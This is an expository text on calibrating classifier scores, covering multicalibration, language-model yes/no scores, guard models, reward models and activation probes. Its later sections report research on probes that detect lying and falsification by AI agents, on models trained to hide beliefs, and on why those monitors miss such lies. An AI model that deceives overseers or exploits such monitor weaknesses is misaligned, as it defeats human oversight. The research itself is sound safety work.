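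The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Tax and colleagues. MCGrad gives boosted decision trees each case's features and current probability, adds the trees' correction to the log-odds, and repeats until the log loss on held-out cases stops falling. The user doesn't have to list the groups, because the trees search for them. On 11 data sets with logistic regression as the starting point, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for Hébert-Johnson's algorithm. In live tests at Meta, it did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24 of 27 classifiers.

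Part of this advantage has little to do with calibration. On the same 24 classifiers, MCGrad improved the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends only on how the scores rank the cases. MCGrad must therefore also have separated the classes better, which Platt scaling can't do because it doesn't change the ranking. In the benchmarks, the trees could pick up curved patterns that logistic regression had missed. Someone with enough data for MCGrad could therefore also consider training a better classifier.

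Both sets of results make sense if we ask whether all groups share the same error. A map that uses only the score can correct a shared error, such as scores that are too large by the same factor for everyone. Hansen and colleagues found simple maps most useful for naive Bayes and support vector machines, whose raw scores are on the wrong scale. If scores are too high for one group and too low for another, as in the mail example, the correction has to use the features as well as the score. A sensible first step is therefore to fit a simple map and draw a separate reliability diagram for each group that matters. If the diagrams are similar, a multicalibration algorithm has little left to correct.

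This check requires labelled cases from every group, which may be expensive. Futami and Ishida show that a sample of known positives and a larger unlabelled sample can be enough if the base rate is known. Suppose 10% of all cases are positive, and 20% of the known positives fall in one group and score range. Positives in that group and range then make up 2% of all cases. If 2.5% of the unlabelled cases fall there, the frequency of positives is 2/2.5, or 0.80, and an average probability of 0.90 would be too high. But if the true base rate is 11%, the frequency is 0.88 and most of the apparent error disappears.

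## Scores from language models, reward models and probes

Many classifiers in current AI systems are large language models, or small programs that read numbers from inside one. They still compute a score and compare it with a cut-off, and people take a large score as a sign of certainty. As with a spam filter, how a score's size can be interpreted depends on how training shaped the scores.

### The difference between two logits

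A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. To use the model as a binary classifier, someone asks a yes/no question and compares the logits of the two answers. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, asked four models whether an answer to a medical question was correct, and divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No":

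exp(z_Yes) / (exp(z_Yes) + exp(z_No)) = σ(z_Yes − z_No)

The score f(x) is the difference between the two logits, z_Yes − z_No, and is in log-odds without any calibration map. If the logits are 14 and 12, the score is 2 and the probability of "Yes" is 0.88.

One way to score a language model's "Yes" answer is to divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The result is the probability that the model's next word is "Yes" rather than "No", which need not be the probability that "Yes" is correct. The formula also leaves out every other token. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 2%, "No" 1%, and openings such as "Well" and "That" the remaining 97%, the score for "Yes" is 67%, based on only 3% of the model's probability. The score also depends on which tokens are counted as answers. If "Yes" has 40%, "yes" 20% and "No" 40%, the score is 50% when only the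 capitalised "Yes" is counted and 60% when both forms are.

### Before and after post-training

Language models first learn to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. This training minimises log loss, a proper scoring rule, which gives some reason to expect good probabilities from the base model. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and hold conversations.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open-weight models before and after post-training. They used multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and measured expected calibration error (ECE) over the probabilities of all four answer letters:

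| Model | Base model | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. The chat format, which marks each message as coming from the user or the assistant, added a little more error.

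The researchers also showed the models one answer at a time and asked whether it was true. On this task, the base version of the smaller Gemma had an ECE of 0.02, and the post-trained version in chat format had 0.65. Base models weren't always well calibrated, since the base version of the smaller Llama had an ECE of 0.19.

The score also depended on who seemed to have given the answer. The post-trained models' average probability of "true" was 0.16 higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's message than when the same answer to the same question appeared in the user's. Moving the answer to the user's message is an easy fix that lowered the ECE by about 0.10 on average.

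One likely cause of the overconfidence is that some post-training no longer uses a proper scoring rule. Suppose "Yes" is the right answer to 70% of questions of some kind. Under log loss, the best probability for "Yes" is 0.7. If training instead gives the model a point for each correct answer, the model scores highest by always picking "Yes", so training pushes the probability towards 1, as minimising the absolute error does. This can't explain every case, because part of post-training usually minimises log loss on example answers.

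*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. They became underconfident when they reasoned before answering. *BaseCal* (2026) tries to recover a post-trained model's calibration from its internal state, using the base model as a guide. It also describes an earlier method that chooses a temperature to make the post-trained model's probabilities match the base model's. Neither method needs labelled cases, but the resulting calibration can only be as good as the base model's.

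### Safety filters

A guard model is a language model that labels a user's prompt, or another model's response, as safe or unsafe. The system then blocks whatever scores above a threshold. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 data sets, computing probabilities from the logits of label tokens such as "safe" and "unsafe". They then tried temperature scaling. The table gives the average ECE in percent for some of the guards:

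| Guard model | Prompts | After temperature scaling | Responses | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 22.7 | 19.4 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 23.2 | 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 24.0 | 22.0 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 18.8 | 18.3 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 |

In the example Liu and colleagues plotted, most of the probabilities from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave a confidence above 90%. Temperature scaling should work well on this kind of overconfidence, but it helped very little and made MD-Judge's calibration worse.

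This may be because Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on one small set of prompts, XSTest, and used it on the others. On XSTest, the temperature more than halved Llama Guard's ECE, from 20.5% to 9.4%. On the other six sets, the average ECE fell only from 29.8% to 29.1%.

Calibration also varied with the model whose responses the guard judged. One guard's ECE was 3% on responses from Qwen and 30% on those from Solar, though part of that difference may be noise from small samples. On prompts that attackers had written to get past safety training, WildGuard had a high F1 score of 92.8% (F1 combines the share of unsafe prompts it catches with the share of its alarms that are right), but its ECE was 34.9%.

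Some guards compute their scores without using answer tokens. ResponseGuard, from Na's *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), compares its internal summary of the conversation with a few learned examples of safe and harmful content. Its score must fall between −10 and 10, which still allows probabilities very close to 0 or 1.

Na compared it with a guard that writes out its reasoning before the verdict. The reasoning may already have settled the verdict before the guard writes it. If so, the logit difference would measure whether the verdict fits the reasoning, not whether the reasoning is right. Regenerating the reasoning changed only 2.5% of the verdicts on text, so counting votes over several attempts wouldn't give a much finer-grained confidence score.

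### What a guard predicts for a blank message

Liu and colleagues also tested the guards on a prompt that consisted of a single space. Llama Guard 2 gave "safe" a probability of 98.9%, while one version of another guard, Aegis, gave it only 29.4%. The original Llama Guard gave "safe" a probability of 75.5% for the space but 18.2% for the single word "unsafe". The word lowered the score by 2.6 in log-odds, although it contains no harmful request.

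Contextual calibration corrects a guard's scores without labelled cases by subtracting the log-odds for a blank message from the log-odds for every case. For Llama Guard 2, this lowers the log-odds of "safe" by 4.5 each time. The method is Platt scaling with a fixed slope and an offset taken from one artificial input. On prompts, it lowered the average ECE for five of six guards, mostly by a small amount, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. On responses, it worsened calibration for seven of nine guards. The method assumes that a guard should be neutral about a blank message, but a blank message is safe, so a good guard should lean towards "safe".

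### Newer guards

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a guard whose score comes from Bayes' rule. Their LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and measures how well it can fill them in, once on the assumption that the text is unsafe and once on the assumption that it is safe. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

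If half of all texts are unsafe, σ(s) is the probability that a text with score s is unsafe. Half of the guard's training examples were unsafe, but the share is far lower in most services. If it is 1%, the usual correction for base rates lowers the probability at a score of 2 from 88% to 7%.

Lek and colleagues compared 13 guards on seven data sets. The table gives averages for six of them:

| Guard model | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
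|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian, 5B | 0.118 | 0.108 | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 |

A guard that always outputs 50% would get a log loss of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.25. Llama Guard 4's log loss is far worse than this, but its Brier score is much better, which suggests that it makes a small number of extremely confident mistakes. A service that sends only doubtful cases to a person would miss these mistakes.

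LLaDA-Guard has the best average on all three measures, but it isn't clear that Bayes' rule is the reason. Lek and colleagues also ran the same network as an ordinary guard that predicts the label directly. That version did worse on ranking and F1, but they don't report its calibration.

ECE also varies widely between data sets, which the averages don't show. Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 0.02 on one set of responses and 0.27 on another, BeaverTails. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guards to be more robust to changes in wording, which cut the ECE of the Llama Guard models on BeaverTails by 35–40%. The 8B version of Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of about 0.23.

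### Rewards have meaning only in pairs

A reward model gives each answer to a prompt a number, the reward, and developers use these numbers to train language models towards answers that people prefer. The training data usually consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one an annotator preferred. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

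where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. As *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, training a reward model is therefore logistic regression on reward differences. The thing to classify is the pair, the score is r_A − r_B, and its sign predicts the winner.

Now add a constant c to the reward of every answer to this prompt. The new difference is (r_A + c) − (r_B + c), which equals the old one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same point about the formula. Every predicted preference stays the same, and so does the training loss. The constant can even be different for each prompt, because the data contain no comparisons between answers to different prompts. Here is an invented example with c = −5:

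| | Reward | Reward after adding −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2.0 | −3.0 |
| Answer B | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| Probability that A is preferred | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The training data fit both columns equally well, even though all the rewards are positive in one and negative in the other. The sign and size of a single reward therefore don't indicate confidence, and the training provides no basis for a rule such as "show only answers with a reward above zero". Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers to one prompt is still safe, because adding the same constant to all their rewards doesn't change their order.

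In practice the constants aren't completely arbitrary. One network computes the rewards for all prompts, so similar prompts will probably get similar constants. A raw reward may therefore carry some information about quality, but measuring how much requires labelled cases.

The scale of the differences between rewards is meaningful, because doubling every difference would change the log loss. A difference of 1.5 corresponds to a predicted 82% chance that annotators would prefer the higher-scoring response. This prediction can be wrong for the same reasons as any classifier's probability. For example, if annotators judged each pair only once, a large network may be able to fit every judgement, and training then keeps increasing the differences, as it does for any separable data.

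The Bradley–Terry model also makes a strong assumption about how preferences combine. If A scores 1 higher than B, and B scores 1 higher than C, the model gives A a 0.73 probability of being preferred to B, and B the same probability of being preferred to C. A then scores 2 higher than C, so the model must give A a 0.88 probability of being preferred to C. Real annotators may not be this consistent, and *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the model as a local approximation to a complicated process.

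Even an accurate difference between two reward scores measures only preference, and an annotator may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy correct one. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests reward models directly against correctness, using questions that each have one correct answer among four candidates. It plots results only for the ten best-calibrated reward models, so the plots don't show how a typical one performs.

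### Probes

A language model represents its input at each layer as long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes one such list, h, and computes a score w·h + b. Researchers train probes to tell from the activations whether a statement is true or whether a model is lying.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes two common kinds of probe. Logistic regression outputs σ(w·h + b), which is at least meant to be a probability. The mass-mean probe sets w to the average activation for deceptive text minus the average for honest text, and compares w·h with a threshold. That score has no natural scale. If all the activations doubled, w would double too, and every score would be four times as large.

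Logistic regression becomes badly overconfident when features far outnumber training cases. Mishra and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on 800 medical statements, and one of their models, Llama 3 8B, has 4,096 activations per layer. Across four models and four styles of writing, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.34. Platt scaling lowered it to 0.14 and isotonic regression to 0.23.

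They consider 0.14 still too high, because people usually want less than 0.05. But each test had only about 100 cases in ten bins, so even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of roughly 0.1 by chance. Most of the remaining error could therefore be noise, although the original 0.34 was too large for noise to explain.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) does not report calibration error for its probes. Their training gave extra weight to the rarer class, which shifts every score, so the paper treats the outputs only as a ranking. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) does fit a calibration map, but cautions that the resulting probabilities are not necessarily the language model's own degrees of belief. About 80% of the statements that a calibrated probe scores at 0.8 are true, but the model may "believe" them more or less strongly than that.

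### Thresholds based on false alarms

Fitting a calibration map for lies requires labelled lies, and nobody has a good collection of the lies that a capable model might tell to hide its goals. Researchers therefore often use the probe to score many ordinary answers that they assume are honest, and set the threshold so that only 1% of those answers score above it. This sets the false-alarm rate on similar answers, but it doesn't determine the chance that a flagged answer is a lie.

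A probe with a high AUC can still be wrong about most of the runs it flags. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, or turns. The probe's AUC was 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs in which an agent had falsified something. Suppose that 1% of runs contain falsification, that each run has ten turns, that one flagged turn is enough to flag the run, and that false alarms are independent. About 18% of honest runs would then be flagged. Among 10,000 runs, the probe would catch 57 bad ones and raise about 1,800 false alarms, so only 3% of flagged runs would be bad. With a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 18.9% of the bad runs.

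Small details in setting the threshold also matter. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated a study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who had reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The probe averages its token scores over each answer, but the published code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens. After Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the probe caught 73.2%.

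### Whether the scores keep their meaning

Cooney and colleagues then tested two probes on models that they had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They trained each probe afresh for each model and set its threshold at 1% of ordinary answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of lies and honest answers that a probe labels correctly, so guessing gives 0.5:

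| | Told to lie: balanced accuracy | Told to lie: AUC | Trained to lie: balanced accuracy | Trained to lie: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

On the models trained to lie, the first probe still scores a lie above an honest answer three times out of four, but its balanced accuracy is 0.52, barely better than chance. If its false-alarm rate stayed at 1%, it caught only about 5% of the lies. Much of the failure therefore comes from the threshold. Scores on questions about hidden behaviour have a different range from scores on everyday requests, so a threshold set on one doesn't suit the other.

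Mishra and colleagues found the same problem across writing styles. When they rewrote their textbook statements as clinical notes, patients' questions or casual messages, the AUC fell by only about 0.10, but one model's best probability threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. On questions from a different medical exam, the scores ranked items little better than chance (AUC between 0.52 and 0.60), which no calibration map can fix.

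A high score can even be strong evidence for the wrong label. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated ones. Probes from some early layers were nearly perfect on the original statements but had an AUC close to 0 on the negated ones, which means they scored almost every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers didn't have this problem.

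One explanation is that a model has no single direction for truth. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared probes trained on different tasks and found that most pairs pointed in nearly unrelated directions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), by contrast, probes for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model carried over between several kinds of truth, but they missed sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds did well on all of them, so a shared direction does exist, though a probe trained on only one kind may not find it.

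Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, recommend first deciding which kind of deception matters, then training a probe for it. A single general probe improved the AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind after seeing the test results improved it by 0.108.

Probes for other tasks show that the errors can go in either direction or be close to zero. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that its probes' probabilities were mostly too low compared with the judgements of a larger language model. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), two probes had an ECE of at most 0.010 on four kinds of text. An ECE that small is easy to reach if almost every case is clear-cut, because confidence and accuracy are then both close to 1.
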